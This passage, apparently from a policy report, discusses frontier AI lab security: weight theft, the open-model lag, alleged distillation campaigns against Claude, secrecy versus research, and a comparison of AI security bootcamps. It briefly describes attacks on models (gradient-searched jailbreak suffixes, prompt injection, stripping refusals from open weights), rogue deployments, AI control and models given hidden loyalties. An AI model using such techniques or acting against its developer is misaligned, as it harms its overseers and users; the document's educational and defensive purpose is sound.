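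These sceptics also distrust numbered security levels. A lab can enforce its policy perfectly and still have its weights stolen by a route the policy doesn't cover. In their experience, organisations often ask for the highest level of protection, refuse the isolation it requires, and adopt something weaker under the same name. The last complaint is hard to dismiss because no lab has yet shown that it can do business at SL5.

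Defenders reply that they aim only to make a top-priority attack more likely to fail than succeed over some period, and the length of that period matters. Suppose a state has a 10% chance of success each month. It then has a 34% chance of getting the weights within four months and a 92% chance within two years. These figures are invented, and real months aren't independent, because an intruder can learn from a failed attempt. But they show how defences can be useful for several months even if a sceptic is right that they will probably fail within two years.

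Most attackers are much weaker than a top state, and measures that only slow a state down may stop a criminal group altogether. Sceptics who call protection pointless must therefore also argue that top states are the only thieves who matter, or that whatever those states steal will soon reach everyone else. Supporters of protection must show that delaying theft justifies the effort, which depends partly on how soon others would have an equally capable model without stealing anything.

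### How far behind the free models are

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the gap between the best open and closed models limits how much a thief gains. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated the gap in May 2026 using an index that combines many tests. Since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On that estimate, someone who steals a model on the day of its release could download a similarly capable one for free about four months later.

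Other measurements give longer gaps. *How far behind are open models* used results from 17 tests to measure how long open models took to match a score after a closed model first reached it. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek matched several of its scores with the open-weight R1 on 20 January 2025, about 4.3 months later. The gap was much longer on tests with private questions. The researchers suspect that developers of open models train on public questions or tune their models to them, and that the gap on real work is longer still.

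They also point out errors that would make the gap look longer than it is. Testers often use Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes run them badly, and closed labs had some exposure to a few of the supposedly private tests.

Britain's AI Security Institute has also made an estimate, reported in NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its findings over time, including a separate one for hacking ability.

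| Measurement | How far open-weight models trail |
| --- | --- |
| Epoch's general index, October 2025 (Epoch AI) | About 3 months |
| Epoch's general index, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| AI Security Institute, leading Chinese models, 2026 (NDTV) | 4 to 7 months |
| Tests with public questions (*How far behind are open models*) | 4 to 6 months |
| Tests with private questions (*How far behind are open models*) | 8 to 10 months |
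| Epoch's index of hacking ability, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

The researchers also disagree about the trend. The AI Security Institute found that the gap was six to ten months for most of 2025 and has since shrunk, while the comparison of 17 tests found that it has grown since January 2025. Four months is a reasonable figure for general ability on well-known tests, but it is probably too low for the abilities that worry security specialists most.

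All these lags are also measured from the date a company releases its model. If the lag is four months, and a thief steals a model when the lab finishes it three months before release, he has it seven months before a free equivalent appears.

Eric Rescorla, a veteran internet security engineer, argues in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026) that it "is not practical to prevent model misuse by sophisticated users" because they can already run capable open models without any restrictions. He would have governments concentrate on limiting the damage that misuse does. A finding from October 2026 supports his view. Researchers at Epoch AI used the open-weight GLM-5.3 to study Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

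The same finding also supports the case for secrecy, because it shows how much a short delay can matter. An attack of this kind works only until users receive the fix. If the makers of browsers and operating systems get a stronger model six months before criminals do, they can use the time to find and repair flaws. The argument depends on somebody using those months this way, since otherwise secrecy only postpones the harm.

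The gap between closed and free models also depends partly on security. If a thief posted a closed model's weights online, the lag for that model would drop to zero. Critics who say that free models will catch up in four months anyway are assuming that this won't happen, so they rely on the protection they consider unnecessary. Nobody can say how much the gap would shrink without that protection, because no theft of this kind from a frontier lab has been made public.

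Whether a slightly old model is good enough depends on the thief. A fraudster who wants convincing emails has little reason to steal a model. A state racing to build the next model, or looking for unknown flaws in a rival's software, may care a lot about having the best current model.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, also lets a competitor copy much of a model's ability without a break-in. It works better if the answers include the reasoning. SemiAnalysis argues in *Are open models catching up* that "nothing stays secret forever" and that the gap between frontier labs and their competitors moves in cycles. A frontier lab jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up, with distillation speeding them up.

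OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported such campaigns in February 2026. Google's example involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways round OpenAI's access restrictions.

Anthropic gave the most detailed account in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), where it accused three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Users of these accounts sometimes asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by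 step. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The White House took up the accusation in April, blaming mostly China-based actors for "industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies named six companies and said they had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The same month Anthropic put the number of suspicious exchanges at nearly 200 million.

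All these counts come from companies that compete with the accused, or from a government in a technology dispute with China. Outsiders can't inspect the account records. Anthropic, which had long supported controls on chip exports, also used its findings to argue for them. The accusations could still be true, but independent evidence would be valuable, and there is little of it.

One check uses writing style. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked leading models to name the company behind texts by 34 models from 11 labs. The best of them correctly identified the company for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for at most 35% of those from the other eight labs. They usually mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT. Desai and colleagues suggest that distillation may be the reason. Ryan Greenblatt,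 chief scientist at Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*.

Both results fit the accusation, but they could also come from training on web pages, which now contain a great deal of text written by Claude and GPT. Moonshot attributes K3's performance to changes in its architecture. A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV also doubts the White House's more specific claim that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model, because K3 was reportedly in internal testing before Fable had been available long enough to be distilled. Even if that objection is correct, Moonshot could have distilled an older Claude model.

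A better test may be possible. Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, train two sets of comparison models, one on the teacher's reasoning and one only on reference answers. They then check which set the suspect model more closely resembles in how well it predicts the teacher's reasoning. The test caught every distilled model at a significance level of 2%, so it should wrongly flag about one independent model in fifty. But they tried it only on small models, and it is unclear whether it would work on a large commercial model trained on data from many sources.

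How much a distiller gains is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls the evidence patchy and guesses that distillation can cut the necessary computing power several-fold, but probably not tenfold. When DeepSeek used its R1 model to train smaller ones, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%, compared with R1's 79.8%. A distiller still needs chips and good engineers, and usually has to let the new model learn by trial and error too, whereas a thief who takes the weights gets the whole model at once.

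Distillation therefore shows that locking up the weights isn't enough, but the critics also have to assume that labs can't do much about distillation. A Reuters report from 26 November 2026, carried by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, suggests they can. In it, people familiar with two Chinese developers said that American safeguards had slowed both. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model that month but missed the date, partly for this reason. Moonshot had turned to models from Google and Meta as Claude and GPT became harder to use.

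The sources are anonymous, and the causes are hard to separate because new American limits on overseas computing power took effect the same month. If the sources are right, making copying harder slows copiers down, but one lab's defences also send them to its competitors. For the delay to last, labs would have to act together or keep their best models off the market.

Some of these defences burden honest users. The American agencies suggest that AI companies show less of a model's reasoning, vary its answers, and send suspected distillers to a weaker model without telling them. Fraudsters often exploit educational accounts and security research programmes, so Anthropic has tightened its checks on both. Academics also distil models, and Toner (2026) told the US Senate that people in the field largely consider this legitimate if the aim isn't a competing product. A doctoral student whose experiment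 resembles a distillation campaign might unknowingly receive a weaker model and publish false results about the stronger one.

### What the law leaves open

The student's problem illustrates the argument that secrecy harms research. Scientists publish their methods so that others can check them, repeat them and build on them. Machine-learning researchers have been unusually keen to do this, often posting papers and code online before peer review. AI companies hired many of these researchers and kept some of their habits, partly because open discussion helps attract staff and produce ideas.

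Open weights extend the norm to the models themselves. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that the release of R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a nearly frontier model. They are equally clear that a developer can't recall open weights after release. When a GPT-4o update in April 2025 turned out to flatter users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month.

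American policy has protected open research since 1985, when President Reagan signed a directive on fundamental research, defined as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Under the directive, the government should leave such research unrestricted as far as possible and classify it if national security requires control.

Export law contains a similar exemption. Telling a foreign colleague in Boston about controlled technology can count as exporting it to that colleague's country, and may need a licence. Results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish are exempt. A university can lose the exemption if it lets a sponsor decide whether it may publish, though the sponsor may check a draft for its own confidential information. The exemption will therefore usually cover the results of a group that studies public models, but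 it may not cover technical documents that a lab sends the group in confidence.

Newer research security rules, which aim to stop foreign interference and theft, apply alongside this exemption. A presidential memorandum of January 2021 requires federally funded American researchers to disclose foreign funding and appointments. Institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding must run a programme that covers cybersecurity, foreign travel, training and export controls. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars members of certain foreign recruitment schemes from federal research awards and makes security training a condition of funding.

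Federal agencies have been phasing in the training requirement since 2025. The National Science Foundation requires the senior people on an application to have completed the training within the previous year. A condensed version takes about an hour and deals mainly with disclosure, international collaboration and risk management, so a researcher can pass it without learning to store a key safely.

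Britain places more of the burden on universities and focuses on particular kinds of work. Some foreign nationals need a government certificate for postgraduate study or research in sensitive subjects. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder, expects universities to check their international partners. The government can also block deals involving sensitive technology, and in 2022 it stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. Unlike the United States, Britain doesn't appear to have one compulsory course for every funded researcher.

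### Evidence that suspicion drives scientists away

The best evidence of harm comes from the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department began in 2018 to fight economic espionage and ended in February 2022. Prosecutors charged a number of academics, often with hiding ties to China rather than stealing anything. Several cases collapsed, including one against Gang Chen, a professor at MIT.

*Caught in the crossfire*, a 2023 paper by Yu Xie and four colleagues, reports a survey of the effects. Between December 2021 and March 2022, 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent on the faculty of American universities answered questions about how safe they felt, whether they had thought of leaving, and whether they would still apply for federal grants.

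| Answer | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Don't feel safe as an academic researcher | 72% |
| Are afraid to conduct research | 42% |
| Have thought about leaving the United States | 61% |
| Intend to avoid federal grants (among those who have held them) | 45% |
| Want to contribute to American leadership in science and technology | 89% |

The survey can't show how many people acted on these feelings. Frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer, there was no comparison group, and violence against Asian Americans during the pandemic also made people feel unsafe. But Xie and colleagues traced scientists' affiliations through more than two million papers and found a steady rise in moves from American to Chinese institutions.

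Later studies measured behaviour more directly. In 2024 Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and two colleagues reported that ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to choose an American doctoral programme between 2016 and 2019. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead. The researchers also estimated that hostility towards China cut the output of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States by 2% to 6%. Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues compared American life scientists who had worked with partners in China to those whose partners were elsewhere. After federal investigations began, the scientists with partners in China fell behind, especially in citations.

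Visa rules and the trade dispute changed in the same years, so none of these figures isolates the effect of security policy. Together they are still good evidence that the United States lost talent and research because of investigations and the suspicion around them. They reveal very little about the burden of physical login keys or short access lists, but are much more relevant to the staff checks at the upper levels of RAND's scheme for protecting insights.

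### Secrecy and power

Some critics worry more about what secrecy lets a company hide than about lost research. A lab can cite security to avoid disclosing a failed safety test. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns to anyone except the companies that might be ignoring those concerns.

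A small group with sole access to a very capable model might also use it to gain power over everyone else. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a company's leaders could use model abilities that nobody outside knows about, or build a hidden loyalty to themselves into a model that a government later adopts. Open weights make such a monopoly harder, and Casper and colleagues list the decentralisation of power as one benefit of open weights.

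But Davidson and his co-authors also want strong security inside labs, because someone who can alter a model undetected can give it a secret loyalty. Weak security wouldn't make a lab more accountable either, because spies and criminals would see the model while the public learned nothing. The critic is really objecting to a company's freedom to decide what outsiders may know, and a law requiring it to publish test results would address that without giving anyone the weights.

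### A short list of secrets

Defenders of security can therefore give up a good deal of secrecy by protecting a few things properly and leaving the rest open. A frontier lab might protect unreleased weights, the training methods that give it a real lead, login secrets, and test notes with instructions that would help someone build a weapon. A university group might protect only the keys that labs have lent it, personal data, and attacks it has reported to a company that hasn't fixed them yet.

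Both could still publish how they test models, their findings in general terms, and what went wrong. Casper and colleagues, writing about open models, reach a compatible conclusion. They want openness about research, methods and evaluations as well as weights.

Researchers sometimes need to study something on the list, and a secure enclave lets them do so without taking it away. Statistical agencies have long used the idea for tax and health records. For an AI model it would work roughly like this:

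1. The researcher proposes an experiment, and the lab checks who she is and what she needs.
2. She writes and tests her program on an open-weight model of a similar design.
3. She sends the program to an isolated machine that holds the secret weights.
4. The program runs there and can examine the model's inner workings.
5. A person or a program checks the results before they leave the machine.

The last step limits what she can study. Suppose a model represents each token as 8,192 two-byte numbers in every layer. Recording a single layer for a million tokens produces about 16 gigabytes, far more than a strict limit on outgoing data would allow. She has to do her analysis inside the enclave and take out only the summary, which may be a few kilobytes. That is workable for a planned experiment but irritating for someone who doesn't yet know what to look for.

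The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project based at Northeastern University, already lets researchers run experiments remotely on the internals of large models. It hosts open-weight models, so it has no secret weights to guard, but it shows that researchers can study a model in detail without having a copy on their own machines.

Many projects don't need an enclave. Someone testing whether a model will help with a cyberattack only needs to question it, perhaps in a version with fewer restrictions. The lab can issue a key that works for one project, expires after three months and gives no access to anything else.

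Controlled access only partly addresses the worry about power, because the lab still decides who gets it. The lab can turn down a critic or ask to approve the paper. A university should refuse that condition to protect its independence and because it might otherwise lose the research exemption. A narrower right to remove confidential details and delay the description of an unfixed flaw would protect the lab almost as well. An independent body that chose the researchers would do more for outside scrutiny, as long as the lab couldn't overrule it.

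### The price in speed

Companies also worry that security will slow them down. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote on X that competition is so intense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". In his view, speed matters more to them than protection even from America's greatest adversaries. The Reuters article that NDTV carried quoted him and reported that some employees who had raised concerns with OpenAI's leaders came away thinking management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic.

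OpenAI replied that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in defences against insiders, criminals and states. It said its recent actions showed that its security programme was working. After Reuters asked for comment, the company announced that it was planning its next "internal security sprint". DePue's remark is one former employee's judgement, and OpenAI did not say in its reply how much time it loses to security.

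Both sides would need to know how much stricter security slows research and how much it lowers the chance of theft. As a rough calculation, suppose a lab is four months ahead of its nearest rival, and stricter security slows its research by 10%, or about 1.2 months of progress over a year. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, security makes up for the slowdown, counting only research speed, once it lowers the year's chance of theft by 30 percentage points. If the slowdown is only 3%, a reduction of nine points is enough. Measures that slow research very little, such as device-bound logins, pass this test easily, while a completely isolated network might fail it.

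The calculation counts only the lab's own interests. If criminals use a stolen model to attack hospitals, the hospitals bear most of the loss, so a company that considers only its own lead will spend too little on security. It may also fear that a rival will skip these precautions and overtake it. A rule that binds every frontier lab would ease that fear, at least among the companies it covers. People who think AI is advancing too fast to be safe may not mind the lost month.

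## What the bootcamps teach, and which threats they leave out

Each of the four views would lead to a different security course. Someone who thinks protecting model weights matters most would teach isolated networks and sealed chips. Someone who worries about people and ideas would teach how recruiters work and what to do when a colleague leaves. Someone who expects ordinary break-ins would start with logins and software updates. Critics of secrecy would spend less time on theft and more on making models hard to misuse.

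Five programmes have published enough detail to compare with these expectations. Most of that detail comes from announcements, which are better evidence of what the organisers planned than of what they taught.

| Programme | Length | Who can join | Cost to the participant | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Security Bootcamp, London 2025 | Four weeks, the last one optional | Machine-learning researchers and engineers new to security | Free, with help for travel, housing and visas | Lectures, pair programming and a final project |
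| AI Security Bootcamp, Singapore 2026 | Seven days | Security professionals new to AI | Free, except for most travel | Lectures, demonstrations, and exercises in attack and defence |
| Cybersecurity Bootcamp for AI Security | Two to six weeks, with a ten-day syllabus | People who want to use security in AI safety work | Free, with some help for travel and housing | A lecture each morning, then laboratory work |
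| XLab guide | Self-paced | Anyone with some machine learning | Free | Reading and coding exercises |
| Warwick | Eight weeks | Researchers with relevant expertise | £3,000 plus travel and housing, with some scholarships | Mostly supervised research |

### London: security for machine-learning researchers

Applicants for the London course needed experience of training or testing neural networks and had to be comfortable programming in Python, but experience in security was optional. According to *Apply to the AI Security Bootcamp*, they filled in a form, took a simple coding test and spoke to one of the organisers.

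The course had three parts. The first covered cryptography and how to break it, the basics of securing Linux (the operating system on most research servers), and attacks on network protocols (the rules computers follow to exchange data).

The second part dealt with the systems people use to build and run models. It covered containers, which package a program with everything it needs and partly separate it from the rest of the machine. It also included a case study on the software supply chain and sessions on securing applications and on the daily work of watching for intruders.

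In the third part, participants were to practise three attacks on models: model extraction, planting hidden behaviours and crafting adversarial inputs. An adversarial input might be a photograph of a cat, altered too slightly for a person to notice, that a model mistakes for a lorry.

Each day began with a lecture or a close look at one serious vulnerability. Participants then spent most of their time pair programming, in which two people work together on the same code, and took reading home for the evening. In the optional last week, they worked on a project with a mentor. They could build a defence, reproduce a major cyberattack in a controlled environment, or try to break into a system with its owner's permission.

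The three taught weeks have 15 working days, and the announcement lists about 11 topics, so each gets a little over a day. A university might spend a whole term on cryptography alone. After such a course, a researcher might be able to recognise a bad design and ask a specialist the right questions, but probably couldn't design a secure system without help.

### Singapore: AI for security professionals

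In one version of the call for the second edition, the organisers asked for applicants with at least five years of hands-on security work. They would send preparatory material on machine learning.

The week was to begin with a threat model for an AI system, which participants would attack and defend over the following days. On the second and third days, they would try to extract a model's weights, remove its trained refusals, and use prompt injection, which hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. They would also study filters that check a model's inputs and outputs.

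The fourth day covered infrastructure, including flaws in NVIDIA's container software, confidential computing, and sandboxes, which are closed environments for running untrusted programs. On the fifth, participants would discuss RAND's report on weights and learn to detect rogue deployments, meaning copies of a model that run outside its developer's control. The sixth covered the power supply, networks and physical security of data centres, with a possible visit to one, and included a session on personnel.

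The last day included AI control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it may be working against its developer. Participants would also look at how governments could check whether anyone was breaking a treaty on AI.

The organisers said security professionals needed this course because ordinary security training doesn't cover the risks of frontier AI, and most existing material on AI security concentrates on problems such as jailbreaks. They didn't explain why they had moved away from machine-learning researchers, but time is a likely reason. No bootcamp can give a researcher the equivalent of five years of full-time security work, but a security professional can probably learn enough about machine learning in a few weeks to see where a model might fail.

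Nitzan Shulman, the security lead in Singapore, is head of cyber security at the Heron AI Security Initiative. The initiative also recruits experienced security professionals, for the four-month research programme described in *Heron AI Security Fellowship*. *AI Security Fellowship*, which may advertise another round of the same programme, offers stipends of $1,000 to $2,000 and does not require a background in AI.

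Career advice in the AI safety community also favours security work. In *We need non cybersecurity people too*, a mentor to people in computing careers describes often telling those already in security to consider staying there instead of retraining as machine-learning researchers. But the mentor also thinks too many people could now move into security, leaving too few for other technical jobs that AI safety needs.

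*How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care* suggests why such a course should be free. Security staff usually depend on their employers to pay for training, and employers pay more readily for courses on legal compliance than for courses on catastrophic risk. The post's author, who founded the Australian AI security training company Mileva Security Labs, reports that even cynical participants leave its course alarmed about AI. This is one seller's impression of paying customers, and the discussion site LessWrong automatically rejected the post, but the point about employers' budgets is plausible regardless.

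The change of audience makes the training less useful to small research groups. A doctoral student who took the London course could go back to her group and improve its security. The Singapore course mainly helps organisations that can hire an experienced professional, and few university groups can.

### Ten weaknesses and ten controls

The Cybersecurity Bootcamp for AI Security has the most orderly syllabus. According to the AI Security Forum, each day covers one weakness and one control, or defence, against it. On eight of the ten days, participants also study a past incident.

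| Day | Weakness | Control | Past incident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Complex systems have routes in that nobody has noticed | Attack trees, and maps of which parts trust each other | Target, 2013 |
| 2 | A compromised computer can misreport its own condition | Remote attestation | Stuxnet, 2010 |
| 3 | A thief can take weights from a chip's memory | Confidential computing on AI chips | None |
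| 4 | Programs on shared hardware leak data through their timing and power use | Separation in hardware | Meltdown and Spectre, 2018 |
| 5 | Someone can alter software before it reaches its users | Checks at every step from source code to installation | XcodeGhost, 2015 |
| 6 | An intruder in one part of a network can move freely to the rest | Zero trust, which means checking every request wherever it comes from | Colonial Pipeline, 2021 |
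| 7 | Malicious software spreads fast in an undivided network | Small, separate zones | NotPetya, 2017 |
| 8 | A stolen login works from any device | Device-bound credentials | RSA SecurID, 2011 |
| 9 | Skilled attackers avoid simple alarms | Monitoring of networks, computers and behaviour | Democratic National Committee, 2015 |
| 10 | The best attackers combine unknown flaws | New defences in hardware and software | None |

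A typical day starts at nine with an hour of lecture and questions. Participants then spend seven hours building the control in pairs, with help from teaching assistants. Over ten days, that makes 70 hours of practice and ten of lectures and questions.

On the eighth day, for example, participants study the breach of RSA, a company that sold small devices that displayed a changing login code. In 2011 an employee opened a spreadsheet attached to a phishing email, and the intruders went on to steal information that weakened those devices for RSA's customers. Participants spend the rest of the day setting up logins that rely on a secret stored only inside the user's own device, which would have been much harder to steal from RSA.

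Case histories make a security control memorable, but they can also make it look like the only one missing. The intruders at Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, logged in through an old remote-access account that needed only a password. The syllabus uses the case to teach zero trust, but the company could also have deleted the account, which takes a few minutes and no new technology. A good instructor would presumably point this out, but a participant who spends seven hours building zero-trust controls will remember those better.

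### Reading, research and shorter courses

Most pages of XLab's guide explain one published paper in plain language, and many include an exercise in which the student reproduces the paper's main result on a small scale. By the end, the student should be able to turn a description of an algorithm into working code.

A topic qualifies for the guide if it scores highly on either of two criteria. The first is relevance to existential risk: the work exposes or fixes a weakness that could seriously threaten humanity, for example by letting someone use a model to design a virus. The second is teaching value, which a paper has if later work builds on it. The guide begins with ways to fool image classifiers because they introduce the methods behind later attacks, even though they threaten few lives themselves.

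One of those later attacks, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, adds a string of apparent nonsense to a dangerous request. It changes the string piece by piece, keeping the changes that make the model more likely to answer. The same string often works on models the attacker has never examined. Students also study a defence that hides the mathematical signal such attacks follow. This defence seems to work until an attacker finds another way to get the signal, and students have to work out why it fails.

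The guide's last main section covers tampering with open-weight models, such as retraining one until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Theft of weights would easily meet the first criterion, but the guide leaves it out because XLab limits AI security to attacks and defences unique to AI systems.

The University of Warwick's programme is harder to compare because participants largely choose what they study. It set aside the first two weeks for introductory seminars and forming teams, and the last for presentations. In between, participants would do research alongside weekly talks and technical workshops. Suggested topics include attacks on models, poisoned training data, privacy, the alignment of AI systems with human values, and regulation.

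Warwick selected people for what they could contribute, including prior work in AI or security and a specific research question, so a complete beginner would have been more likely to get into the AI Security Forum's course. The full scholarships covered the fee and a room on campus, and were for students and researchers within about five years of their doctorate.

Harvard's single session on security covered less but had well-chosen reading. Ege Cakar, a student who wrote up the session, lists RAND's report on weights and part of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*. Anderson divides opponents by motive into spies, criminals, hobbyists and researchers, and people who harass others. Barak's lecture included the history of MD5, a method for making digital fingerprints of files. Researchers found the first flaw in MD5 in 1993 and could fully defeat the method by 2004, but people kept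 using it. In 2012 investigators discovered that the spying program Flame had exploited MD5 to pose as Microsoft software. Barak taught that attackers can do at least as much as the attacks in research papers show.

EDUCAUSE, an association for computing in higher education, has a course for university security staff called *Applied AI Security for Higher Ed Professionals*. It consists of four online sessions in May 2026, six hours in total. Participants attack language models in a simulated university and then build the defences. EDUCAUSE says most university security teams have never tested the AI systems their institutions use.

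### An attack tree for a group of twelve

The first day of the AI Security Forum's course is about attack trees. An attack tree is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the routes to that goal below it, with each route divided into the steps the attacker has to complete. A group can use it to turn a vague worry into a list of things to fix.

This example uses the group of twelve that holds one borrowed key to an unreleased model, before it has improved its security. The attacker wants to steal the key within a year. The probabilities below are invented, and the calculation treats every step and route as independent.

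| Route | First step | Second step | Third step | Chance that the route succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing | A member types a password into a fake site: 0.30 | The password gets the attacker in: 0.80 | The account leads to the key: 0.90 | 0.216 |
| Poisoned package | A member installs one: 0.10 | It finds the key on that computer: 0.50 | None | 0.05 |
| Old account | An intruder gets into one: 0.20 | It still opens the folder with the key: 0.05 | None | 0.01 |

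The 0.30 covers the whole group over a year and corresponds to a 3% chance for each of the twelve members. The 0.80 is high because a password is often enough to log in, though some services block logins from unfamiliar places. The 0.90 is higher because someone once emailed the key to everybody.

The figure for the poisoned package is 0.50 because about half the members keep the key on the computer where they run their code. The last figure is low because most former members had left before the lab lent the key, so few old accounts can open the folder.

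An attacker has to complete every step on a route, so the group multiplies the chances of the steps. For phishing, that gives 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.216. The chance that all three routes fail is 0.784 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.74, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 26%. Adding the chances of the three routes gives nearly 28%, which is too high because it counts twice any year in which two routes succeed.

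Suppose the group introduces device-bound credentials. The chance that a stolen password works falls from 0.80 to 0.05; it stays above zero because a forgotten service might still accept passwords. The chance of a successful phishing attack is then 0.0135, and the total falls to about 7%. Deleting every old account instead would have lowered the total by less than one percentage point.

Poisoned packages now account for most of the remaining risk in the tree, so the next step is to move the key off the computers where members run unfamiliar code. If that lowers the 0.50 to 0.05, the total falls to about 3%.

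The numbers are guesses, so the group should check whether its decision depends on them. If the chance that someone falls for a fake site is 0.10, device-bound credentials cut the total from 13% to 6%. If it is 0.60, they cut it from 47% to 8%. Device-bound credentials are the best single change in both cases, so the group can act without knowing the true figure.

A missing route is harder to spot, because the group can't find it by calculation. This tree has no branch for a member who sells the key or gives it up under pressure. If that route has a 10% chance, the total after the improvement is about 16%, more than double what the group believed. People tend to list the attacks they have studied, so a course's graduates are likely to omit the routes it didn't cover.

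The tree also doesn't account for attackers changing their plans. When stolen passwords stop working, some attackers will switch to malicious software. If this raises the chance for the poisoned package from 0.05 to 0.15, the improved total is 17% rather than 7%, which is still below the original 26%.

Finally, the routes may not be independent. A member who is careless about clicking links may also be careless about installing software, in which case successful attacks would tend to fall in the same years. The chance of at least one theft would then be somewhat lower than 26%, but a year with one theft would be more likely to include another.

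### Comparing the courses with the threats

The syllabuses differ partly because people mean different things by AI security. *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern* (2026), a post by the founder of Mileva Security Labs, distinguishes three meanings: protecting AI systems from outside manipulation, using AI to attack or defend computers, and stopping states from stealing models from frontier labs. The post warns that interest in the third is crowding out the first.

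The courses don't support that warning. Four of the five give substantial time to attacks on models, as the comparison below shows, based only on their published topics.

| Threat | London | Singapore | Cybersecurity Bootcamp | XLab guide | Warwick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theft of weights | Some: model extraction and secure infrastructure | A lot: extraction, sealed chips, data centres, RAND's report | A lot: attestation, sealed chips, hardware leaks | Left out on purpose | Not listed |
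| Theft of insights | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed, though access controls help | Left out on purpose | Not listed |
| Insiders | Not listed | One session on personnel | Not listed, though monitoring helps | Not listed | Not listed |
| Ordinary weaknesses | A lot: servers, networks, applications, suppliers | Some: container flaws and connections between tools | A lot: logins, networks, suppliers, detection | Not listed | Poisoned data and suppliers, as research topics |
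| Attacks on a model's behaviour | A lot: one part of three | A lot: two days of seven | Not listed | Nearly everything | A lot |

No course covers every threat, so the best choice depends on which threats someone considers most serious. The Singapore course and the first week of the AI Security Forum's course suit people who think protecting model weights is the priority. The second week of the Forum's course and much of the London course suit people who worry about ordinary security weaknesses. Critics who expect free models to catch up have most reason to use XLab's guide, because it covers the misuse of models that anyone can download. No course is an obvious fit for people who think that ideas and employees are the main danger.

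A stronger complaint would be that insiders and daily habits get little time because hardware and attacks on models take so much of it. The Singapore plan supports the part about insiders, since only one of its 27 items, counting the possible site visit, concerns personnel. At least two others, on rogue deployments and AI control, are about models that might misbehave. In the abstract of a talk for an AI Security Forum event, Buck Shlegeris, who advises the forum's bootcamp, describes this problem as an insider threat from AI and says it will need new kinds of solution. So the course may well spend more time on AI systems that act against their developer than on people who do, although all the public cases of insider theft involve people.

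Three of the ten days in the AI Security Forum's syllabus are mainly about using special hardware to protect data or check which program is running. No day is about recruiting, blackmail or staff departures, the attacks through people that worried RAND's experts most.

An instructor could spend an hour on insiders under the heading of threat modelling, and a participant could choose the same subject for a final project, so the lists of topics may not show everything that is taught. But a subject that depends on the instructor's interest is easy to skip, and none of the London, Singapore or AI Security Forum plans guarantees that participants will learn how to handle someone's departure.

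The complaint is less accurate about ordinary attacks. The AI Security Forum's course covers device-bound credentials, poisoned software and networks that let intruders move freely. The London syllabus also includes the software supply chain. The syllabuses leave out the routine work around these controls: installing updates on time, keeping a list of accounts, closing them when people leave, and knowing whom to call outside working hours.

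A graduate of the ten-day course would have known how to protect the European supercomputers that intruders entered with stolen logins in 2020. They would also recognise the poisoned LiteLLM packages as a supply-chain attack. The sixth and seventh days are relevant to the July 2026 break-in at OpenAI, in which one weak service gave access to many others.

The same graduate would have learned less about cases like that of Linwei Ding, who had permission to open the files he took from Google. Only the ninth day, on monitoring, comes close to that subject. No syllabus has a session on hidden recorders or on strangers who ask friendly questions at conferences. None lists distillation as a way to copy a model, and the closest sessions are those on model extraction.

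### Specialists and staff induction

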